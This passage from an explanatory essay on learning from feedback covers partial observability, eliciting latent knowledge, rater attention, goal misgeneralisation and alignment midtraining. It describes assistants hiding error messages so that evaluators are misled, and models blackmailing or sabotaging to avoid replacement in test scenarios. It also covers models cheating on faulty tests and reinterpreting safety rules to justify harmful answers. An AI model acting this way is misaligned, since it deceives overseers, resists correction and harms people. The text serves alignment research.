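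The wheels became clearly faster from one person to the next. But when participants were tested after their attempts, the last people in the chains were no better than the first at predicting which of two new wheels would be faster. In the other condition, participants could also pass on a written theory of what makes a wheel fast. The theories didn't produce faster wheels or better overall understanding. Most were wrong or covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited a theory about one factor tried fewer kinds of wheel and learned less about the other factor.

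Critics dispute the conclusion. *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (Osiurak and colleagues, 2021) reports a partial replication in which people's understanding did improve along with the wheels. A test of predictions may also miss practical knowledge that people use when they move the weights. With only four weights to move and exact speeds to compare, even fairly blind trial and error will make progress as long as people keep the better wheels.

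The experiment also differs from the cassava case in one important way, because every participant saw each wheel's speed immediately. It shows that participants could improve the wheels with little understanding of the cause when they could see the effect. A closer test would hide the speeds from participants and let later groups copy only from chains whose wheels had done well.

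## Consequences the evaluator does not see

Asking for feedback later helps only if the evaluator can see the outcome by then. The simulated customers who thanked an agent that had not changed their bookings never could. Users of a software assistant that works in the background are often in the same position. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the effects of training on the resulting feedback.

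In their model the assistant sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it. Let $\vec{s}$ be the whole course of events, $\vec{o}$ the part the evaluator observes, and $G(\vec{s})$ the *return*, which is the total value of those events to the evaluator. From the observations the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, a probability for each course of events that might lie behind them. The chance that they prefer one set of observations to another is then

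$$P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid \vec{o})}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid \vec{o}\,')}[G]\big)\Big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently their choices follow their expectations. This is the usual preference model with expected returns in place of real ones.

Ordinary training takes each rating as a verdict on what really happened. Suppose that it has unlimited comparisons and that a given course of events always produces the same observations $O(\vec{s})$. It then learns the apparent return

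$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid O(\vec{s}))}[G]$$

and favours whichever policy looks best on average. The same holds for methods that adjust the policy on the comparisons directly.

### Hiding failures and proving successes

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues split the gap between the two into an average overestimation $\bar{E}^+$, from events that look better than they are, and an average underestimation $\bar{E}^-$, from events that look worse. They then define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

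- *Deceptive inflation*: $\bar{E}^+$ is higher than for the reference policy, and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$.
- *Overjustification*: $\bar{E}^-$ is lower than for the reference policy, and so is $J$.

A doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next step. The advisor is better informed, but the project suffers. The definitions of overjustification and deceptive inflation don't mention intentions, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without having any representation of what the evaluator believes.

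Their theorem compares a truly best policy that doesn't look best with a policy that looks best but isn't. If observations are deterministic, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes only a few lines. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher. It therefore has either more overestimation ($\bar{E}^+$) or less underestimation ($\bar{E}^-$). More overestimation with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

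In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the return, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more. A log that ends after the drivers has two possible explanations. Either the assistant stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a return of −5. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability $h$ values such a log at $1 - 6h$. The table gives the average return of each policy in two settings.

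| | Stop after the drivers | Try, with errors visible | Try, with errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs half the time: true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Apparent value at $h = 0.5$ | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| CUDA installs one time in ten: true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Apparent value at $h = 0.9$ | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the assistant should attempt the installation with errors visible, but it learns to hide them. A visible failure scores −4 and a silent log scores −2, so suppressing the message gains two points whenever the installation fails. This behavior is deceptive inflation, and it is no longer advantageous only when $h$ exceeds 5/6.

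In the second setting, installing CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. A very suspicious evaluator mistakes stopping for a cover-up, so the assistant learns to attempt the CUDA installation anyway and leave any errors visible, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification. No level of suspicion would teach the assistant to stop, because an attempt with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better to the evaluator than stopping does.

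The right level of suspicion also depends on how the assistant currently behaves. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would be right on average even without observing anything. But training keeps changing the policy. Suppose the evaluator in the first setting has correctly learned that the assistant never hides errors. The evaluator would then interpret a silent log as a harmless stop worth 1. This would raise the apparent value of hiding errors to 6, so the next round of training would teach the assistant to hide them.

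When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on this example, the assistants switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the point given by the formula. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Experiments with people provide better evidence of that, and Lang and Forré cite one in which language models came to mislead evaluators who had too little time or skill to check the models' answers and programs. The mathematical model also leaves out the danger that the assistant might write the evaluator's observations itself, for instance by reporting that an investment has grown when it hasn't.

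### If the learner knows what the evaluator saw

Part of the trouble is that ordinary training credits the rating to the wrong events. A learner that knew what the evaluator had seen, and what they would conclude from it, could interpret the rating correctly. Lang and colleagues ask how much such a learner could find out from unlimited comparisons. Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards of single moments into returns, and $\mathbf{B}$ the operation that turns returns into the evaluator's expectations. A return function $\tilde{G}$ then fits all the feedback if and only if

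$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ does not affect which policy is best. $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes to the returns that leave all the evaluator's expectations unchanged, and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the return functions that sums of momentary rewards can produce. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of the two the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return function up to the constant $c$.

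Their second example has no ambiguity. An assistant installs Python, worth 1, and may then try to install NumPy, a Python library worth another 5. A failed attempt costs 1 and shows up in the log. A successful one leaves no trace unless the assistant asks for a long report, which costs 1 because the evaluator doesn't want to read it. Suppose that NumPy installs half the time and that the evaluator takes silence to mean success with probability 0.1. A silent log is then worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 6 = 1.5$ to them, and ordinary training makes the assistant ask for the report. (At a probability of 0.9, silence is worth 5.5, and the assistant learns not to attempt the installation at all.)

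A learner that knows about the 0.1 can do better. It compares the logs of two failed NumPy installations, one with Python and one without, and finds that Python is worth 1. The evaluator interprets both logs with certainty. The learner can then solve $1.5 = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times V$ for $V$, the value of a silent success. It gets the correct answer, 6, and so learns to install NumPy quietly.

The CUDA example has an ambiguity that more data cannot remove. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. If we add 100 to the value of succeeding with messages off and subtract 100 from the value of succeeding with messages on, the evaluator's expectations and choices all stay the same. A learner that learns this return function will switch the messages off, even if it has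 a perfect model of what the evaluator saw.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in four settings of the two examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three settings and hid errors in the fourth. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was also ambiguous.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs leads to only a small mistake about the return function. How small the first mistake must be depends on the example. In the NumPy example, a learner that assumes 0.11 in place of 0.1 calculates that a silent success is worth about 5.5 and still chooses the right policy. One that assumes 0.2 gets 3.5 and goes back to asking for the report.

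Nobody can write down a real person's probabilities for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs through *features*, the higher-level properties that a person actually thinks about. Let the list $\lambda(\xi)$ state how strongly each feature is present in a course of events $\xi$, let $\epsilon(o)$ state how strongly the evaluator believes each to be present after observing $o$, and let $R$ be the value they attach to each feature. Then

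$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean that we multiply each feature's strength by its value and add up the results. The true return uses the real features, and the evaluator's rating uses the believed ones. An evaluator who praises a robot hand because it seems to hold the ball is still giving correct information about the value of holding the ball. The learner only has to credit the praise to the grasp the evaluator thought they saw.

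This works without ambiguity if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose an evaluator cares whether a program works and whether it is readable, but always believes that a program has either both properties or neither. Their ratings then reveal only the combined value of the two. Rating one program that they believe to be readable but broken would reveal the value of each. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if scaling the believed feature lists and adding them together can produce every feature list that can really occur.

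Lang and Forré show that the learner can use its own features without knowing the evaluator's, provided that a linear translation from its features to the evaluator's exists and fits the evaluator's beliefs about the observations. They suggest that the internal representations of large language models might supply such features, but they haven't tested this preliminary proposal.

### When the learner has to estimate the state as well

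So far the learner has known the true course of events. Often it must infer part of that too, such as whether a user is confused or in a hurry. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in the learned reward when the learner estimates a hidden state step by step, using a slightly wrong model of how the state changes and what observations it produces. The error has three parts. One shrinks as people make more comparisons, and another comes from a technical adjustment to the fit. The third comes from the wrong model, and more comparisons don't remove it.

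The bounds require a finite number of states, a model of roughly the right form whose parameters are already close to the true ones, and a hidden state that forgets its past quickly enough. The last condition is

$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Both $\kappa$'s lie between 0 and 1. $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap across different present states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. As time passes, the expected error in the estimated state stays below a fixed amount times $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

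The condition is stricter when observations are more informative, because each update then relies more heavily on a model that is slightly wrong. With $\kappa_\Phi = 0.2$, for instance, $\kappa_P$ has to be above 0.7. Passing moods may satisfy the condition, but a trait that never changes, such as a student's family income over the course of a conversation, has $\kappa_P = 0$ and always fails it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning about a permanent trait may still work, even though these bounds don't guarantee it. Swamy and colleagues' learners, for example, inferred a constant fact from their history.

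### Training a system to say what it knows

A more direct remedy is to ask the assistant what happened. That helps if it answers honestly, but people have to train it to answer honestly with the same limited feedback. AI researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

In their setting, a system answers questions about facts, for example whether a piece of code is correct. Let $Y$ be the truth, $D$ the system's answer and $E$ the evaluator's best guess. The system earns 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. An answer is *honest* if it is the value of $Y$ that the system itself considers most likely. An *evaluation simulator* is a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct.

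The first theorem concerns *learnable mistakes*. The evaluator makes one if, in some training situation,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid \mathbf{pa}) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa})$$

where $\mathbf{pa}$ is everything the system observes, including the question. In other words, the system's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If such mistakes occur in training, every *robustly capable* system is dishonest, which means every system that chooses an optimal policy however the situation shifts.

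Suppose that 90 percent of programs with a certain pattern contain a subtle bug, and that the engineer who checks them misses 70 percent of these bugs but never rejects a correct program. The engineer then approves 73 percent of such programs. If a system is rewarded for matching the engineer's verdict, it earns 0.73 on average by always answering "correct" and 0.27 by honestly answering "buggy". Random errors don't have this effect. If the engineer instead gave the wrong verdict on 10 percent of programs regardless of their content, the honest answer would match the verdict 82 percent of the time and would still earn more.

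The second theorem gives conditions under which the obvious remedy, training only on questions that evaluators get right, can fail. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of training situations. Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in $\mathcal{S}$ but does make one in some situation $\sigma \notin \mathcal{S}$, and that the training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, matching the truth and matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator's beliefs agree with the truth throughout $\mathcal{S}$, both goals lead to the same answers there, and a system that pursues either one passes training. In $\sigma$, the two goals lead to different answers.

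The second theorem depends mostly on the indifference assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem therefore limits what developers can be certain of, but it does not give a probability for the bad outcome. Training might strongly favour honest systems, for instance because reporting a belief is simpler than working out what an engineer would say about it, or it might do the opposite. The "impossibility" in the title refers to a guarantee based on behaviour alone. It does not rule out methods that analyse a network's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such interpretability tools to provide feedback.

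The first theorem is stronger because it covers every robustly capable system, but it also assumes more. It holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the answer affects nothing except the score. The system has to be optimal under every shift, which no real system is, and a weaker one might report the bug because it fails to notice the engineer's blind spot. Both theorems also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover the missing concepts that Wentworth and Demski worry about.

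Friedl and colleagues also have a positive result. If the system observes enough to settle the question and is capable enough to use what it observes, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so correct feedback rewards honesty. Better evaluation is therefore worth having even without a guarantee, because the two goals no longer diverge on any kind of question that evaluators learn to judge correctly.

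### Large differences that are hard to notice

Evaluators can also miss something that is right in front of them. A rater who skims two long answers may overlook a false claim in one of them, although both are on the screen in full. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a comparison by its log odds, the logarithm of how many times more often people choose one answer than the other:

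$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would find after careful thought, $\beta$ measures how much attention the rater gives that difference, and $\eta$ is any tendency unrelated to the difference, such as a habit of picking the first answer. In the standard preference model, $\eta = 0$ and $\beta$ is the same for every comparison.

One pair of answers might differ by $\Delta = 0.2$ and get full attention ($\beta = 1$), while another differs by $\Delta = 4$, because one answer contains a subtle falsehood, but gets a twentieth of the attention. The log odds are $\beta\Delta = 0.2$ for both pairs, so raters choose the better answer 55 percent of the time and the reward model learns a gap of 0.2. Optimisation will then favour the answer with the falsehood if it also has visible polish worth 0.5. More labels don't help to distinguish the two pairs,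 because the choices depend only on $\beta\Delta$. Even finding out which answer is better takes on the order of $1/(\beta^2\Delta^2)$ labels, which for a given $\Delta$ is 400 times as many at a twentieth of the attention.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose that answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so raters easily spot what is wrong with C ($\beta = 0.5$). A is long and dense, and raters pay little attention when comparing it with the others ($\beta = 0.1$ against B and 0.05 against C). A beats each of the others 52.5 percent of the time, and B beats C 62 percent of the time. If every pair comes up equally often, the standard model ranks answers by their average share of wins, which is the Borda count again. That share is 52.5 percent for A and 54.9 percent for B, so B ranks first although most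 raters prefer A to B.

The standard model cannot fit such data exactly. Xing proves that it can do so only if the log odds add up to zero around every circle of comparisons. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $0.1 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, and found more circularity than chance would produce. That is a reason to doubt that a single score describes the votes, but uneven attention isn't the only possible cause. Voters who want different things can also produce circularity, even if each of them reads every answer carefully.

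Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are right either. If all raters gave a small bonus to answers in a familiar format, the log odds would still add up to zero, and the bonus would become part of the reward.

The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the labels. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of a difference that single choices didn't. A company could record how long its raters take, though a quick choice between two chatbot answers may mean either that the difference was obvious or that the rater didn't look for one. Giving raters more time, or tools that point out possible errors, changes $\beta$ itself. In the example with the falsehood, doubling the attention would cut the number of labels needed to a quarter.

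## How the same feedback can teach different values

Even if an evaluator sees everything, reads every answer carefully and never makes a mistake, the feedback will still fit more than one value. Someone who always picks cream cheese over Brie may be saving money, like American things, or just like cream cheese. This problem is called *underdetermination* because the evidence doesn't settle which of several explanations is right.

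Many rules can fit the same feedback. Suppose five yes-or-no properties describe a situation, so there are $2^5 = 32$ kinds of situation, and a rule assigns either approval or disapproval to an action in each kind. There are then $2^{32}$ possible rules, about 4.3 billion. Feedback on 20 of the kinds eliminates nearly all of them but leaves $2^{12} = 4096$ that fit all of it. In each of the 12 remaining kinds, half of these rules assign approval and half assign disapproval. Repeating the feedback on the first 20 kinds doesn't eliminate any of the 4096 rules.

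The learner still has to do something in the other 12 kinds, and what it does depends on which rules it favoured to begin with. For two considerations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)}$$

If both considerations predict the approved action equally well in every training case, the last factor is 1, and the learner's initial odds between them don't change. A neural network doesn't calculate these odds, but it also settles on one of the many rules that fit the training cases, and the concepts it learned earlier influence which one. Unlike the robot that had no feature for a person's body, such a learner may well have the right concept and still adopt a rule based on a different one.

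Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded an agent in a simple platform game for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct in every training game. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

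Chatbots can go wrong in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question is unclear. The team wrote examples of the model doing this, but after training it asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the examples also fit the simpler rule of always asking.

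### Two explanations for the same cheeses

The Gemini team could have fixed this with examples of clear questions and direct answers. That works when developers can foresee the cases in which two rules come apart. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to change what the learner brings to the examples instead. Their method has three steps:

1. The developers write a *model spec*, a document that describes how the model should behave and why.
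2. A language model generates a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec, and the developers train the new model on them. By default they do this before the new model has learned to hold a conversation.
3. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the behaviour.

The researchers wrote two specs for the same cheese preferences. One explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by a fondness for American things. Each spec had its own set of documents, which look like ordinary web pages. In the *Model Spec Midtraining* dataset, for example, one document is a survey of the food preferences of Llama, the model in the experiment, and another is a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, supposedly written by Llama. The researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on one set of documents, and then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.

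The two models learned different values. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas the cheese conversations didn't cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the conversations strengthened the values even though they didn't mention art or politics. A plausible explanation is that the documents linked a preference for cream cheese to a value, so training the preference also strengthened the value.

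The documents changed $P(h_1)/P(h_2)$, and the cheese data did not change the ratio further. The experiment worked equally well with either value, which is good evidence that the reasons in the documents determined which value the model learned. It also means that the method does not protect against a spec that gives a bad reason. If the developers had cared about cost but mistakenly written about America, the cheese conversations would not have revealed the mistake.

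### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tested the method on *agentic misalignment*, their term for a model taking harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In these tests the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why reasoning that the end justifies the means often fails. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with no email or tools.

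The researchers compared their method with the supervised part of *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model on answers together with written reasoning about the spec. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model misbehaved.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68 | 54 |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

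Neither the documents nor the demonstrations came close to this result on their own. The combination beat the baseline even when the demonstrations used in the combination contained no written-out reasoning.

The documents may help mainly by reducing how many demonstrations are needed. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations than the baseline for the same result, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer. For Qwen3, the baseline caught up with enough demonstrations, and both results approached zero. Either the documents only reduce the number of demonstrations needed, or the test had become too easy to show any remaining difference. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out.

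The order of training differed between the two experiments. In the comments on a cross-post of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the email tests used models already trained as assistants because the team wanted to see whether the method helps with finished products. A commenter worries that a model that already has a concept of itself might take the documents as evidence of what its trainers want to see and play along, whereas a model that reads them first might simply learn that they describe what it is like. The email tests can't distinguish these cases, because both models would behave well as long as playing along seemed worthwhile.

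### The same refusal, with and without ethics

In the cheese experiment the reasons came from documents, but they can also be part of the demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what Anthropic learned when it tried to stop its model Claude from blackmailing people in tests of this kind. Anthropic used its own models, training system and tests, so the results still need outside confirmation.

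The team first generated scenarios that resembled the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

They then generated new transcripts by further instructing the assistant, for example, to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and they deleted these extra instructions before training. The assistant again resisted every temptation, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more often, where before it had tended to ignore the unethical option. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3 percent. Results were similar when all the datasets had the same number of transcripts.

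If the model had learned only which action to take, the two datasets should have worked about equally well, so the words around the action mattered. But the transcripts probably differed in more than their reasons, since an assistant told to be open and careful will also write in a different tone. A cleaner test would keep the action, length and tone the same and replace the ethical reasons with irrelevant ones.

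Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient result from *difficult advice*, conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests, which had brought the rate down to about 1 percent. Advising a person is quite unlike reading one's own termination notice in an inbox, so the model can't simply have memorised the right response.

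A language model wrote these conversations in stages. It drafted a user's problem based on a section of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's version of a model spec), improved the draft, and wrote an answer. It then reread the conversation alongside that section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better. Skipping the step that improved the user's problem made no clear difference (2 percent). Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no training. The quality of the answers evidently matters a great deal, although rewriting can change the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

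In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This shows that its earlier safety training had taught it to rely on a proxy. The name Claude had accompanied good behaviour throughout training, but it has nothing to do with whether sabotage is wrong. Training on scenarios that resemble the tests had a similar weakness. It reduced misbehaviour on those tests without improving behaviour in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors.

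Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini gives partial support from another company. Conversations that demonstrated the desired traits improved behaviour on all the safety tests, and adding documents about the traits helped on most of the tests. However, the team got nothing useful from the documents for weeks. Its early models could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

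### Rules, explained rules and more rules

If reasons help, a spec should perhaps explain its rules. But explanations may be vague, and more detailed rules might cover more cases. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules, using the same amount of training data for each. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second.

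Both additions lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the email tests. They differed more clearly on what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened, in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with many subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

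Explanations would plausibly help here. A bare rule against harm leaves the model to decide what counts as harm, and it can decide in its own favour. Knowing the rule's purpose makes it harder to argue that an obvious case falls outside it.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found no such benefit. It also used five rules, including avoiding harm, honesty and a preference for certain cheeses. One version of the training gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other four rules from a commitment to America. In that third version, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The training worked in that the models cited the reasons they had learned when asked to explain their preferences.

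The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. All three versions learned to do it. Their earlier training slowed this learning at first, but by the end they gave harmful answers about as often as a model that had never learned the rules. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an excuse for why the rules didn't apply (for instance, that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon"), compared with 34 percent for the model without the rules. The version with reasons made such excuses about as often as the other two.

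The two studies differed in what they tested and in the reasons for the rules. Li and colleagues measured how models behaved after training that supported the rules, while Khursheed and colleagues went on to reward the opposite. If a rule against harm exists because blades injure people, it clearly covers a small blade, but this is hard to tell if the rule exists to protect America's standing in AI. That might be why the explanation didn't help. However, Khursheed and colleagues tested only one small model and trained it once on each constitution, so the difference in results could also come from the model or from chance.

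### Bad behaviour with permission

Reasons can also change what a learner takes from bad behaviour. Researchers have found that teaching a model one narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave worse in general. For example, models that learn to cheat on programming tests may also become more deceptive and more willing to help people who want to do harm. In 2025 several teams found that this effect depends on how the training instructions describe the misconduct. In a method called *inoculation prompting*, the training prompts explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained this way were less likely to show the behaviour when nobody asked for it.

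Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated an experiment of this kind with rewards. They trained a model on programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. With ordinary instructions, it learned to cheat and also behaved worse in unrelated situations. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to.

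The rewards were the same in both cases, but the cheating implied different things about the model. A model that cheats when cheating is forbidden is the sort that breaks rules, and other kinds of rule-breaking fit the same character. If cheating is allowed, it fits a character that does as it's told. Someone who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually start lying to their family, because everyone at the table has agreed to the bluffing. Kutasov and colleagues mention the reverse effect. Training on a transcript of the assistant behaving well improved the model more when the instructions had urged the assistant to be ruthless.

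The protection has limits. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained with such a prompt on insecure code still misbehaved when later given certain instructions, including some harmless ones. Their unwanted behaviour had become tied to a context instead of disappearing.

Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model the reason in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat with ordinary instructions, it behaved worse in unrelated situations than a model that had never read the documents. In a comparison experiment, they used documents that linked cheating to a new habit, judging actions by their consequences.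 This time the link did affect what the model learned from cheating, and it also gave more such judgements.

They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. These models have presumably learned from ordinary text that cheats are bad people, and 200 million tokens of documents didn't undo that. This limits what the cheese experiment suggests. A learner with no strong view already, as with cream cheese and America, learns a wrong reason as readily as a right one. But if it already has a strong view, even a reason it can repeat and defend may not affect what later training teaches it.

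### Learning a reason and acting on it

The model that read about affordability chose cheaper things, but affordability may not have been its reason. It may instead have learned that it is a thrifty character and that thrifty characters like buses and plain clothes. One could test this by changing the prices but not the items, for instance by telling the model that Brie now costs half as much as cream cheese. The model should switch to Brie if its choices depend on affordability, and stay with cream cheese if it has only learned which things thrifty people like.

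Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a larger version of the cheese experiment. Their models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. The researchers trained some models on documents about a charter, which gives each job to a qualified crew, favouring those that have had less work, without regard to price. They trained others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time.

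The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the charter and profit conflicted and the dispatcher chose profit. Models that had read about the charter followed it only 13 percent of the time. When the 164 examples instead favoured the charter, models that had read about profit chose it 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

Only the two percent of examples where the motives conflicted carried information about which to follow, because the other 8,028 fitted both. Suppose a learner starts out a million to one in favour of the charter, and whichever motive is right predicts the choice 90 percent of the time when the two conflict. Each example that favours profit divides the odds by 9, so seven of them are enough to make profit the more likely motive. Developers still have a practical problem, because nobody can check thousands of examples for the few that distinguish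 between two values.

The price test shows what the models' behaviour was tracking. When the researchers raised the price of the crew that the charter favoured, models without the 164 examples kept choosing it. Models with them chose it less and less as the price rose. Yet in conversation, both kinds of model described and endorsed the charter about equally well. (How far a model's stated reasons match its behaviour in general is a question of its own.)

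Reading about a rule was also a weak substitute for seeing it applied. In another experiment, the team demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time if it had read about the charter and 19 percent if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains were even smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

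A learner also has to be able to understand the reason. In the cheese experiment, Llama already had the concepts it needed, price and country. Telling a robot arm to keep away from someone's body will achieve nothing if the arm can't represent bodies. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same whether or not it had read the documents. This may be because it couldn't use them, though it had also read fewer documents than the larger models.

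The evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to train values into a model and found that the advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training on stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs made a difference on questions similar to the stories, but no overall difference when the model worked with tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's experiment used fictional scenarios instead of a spec and left out all safety training.

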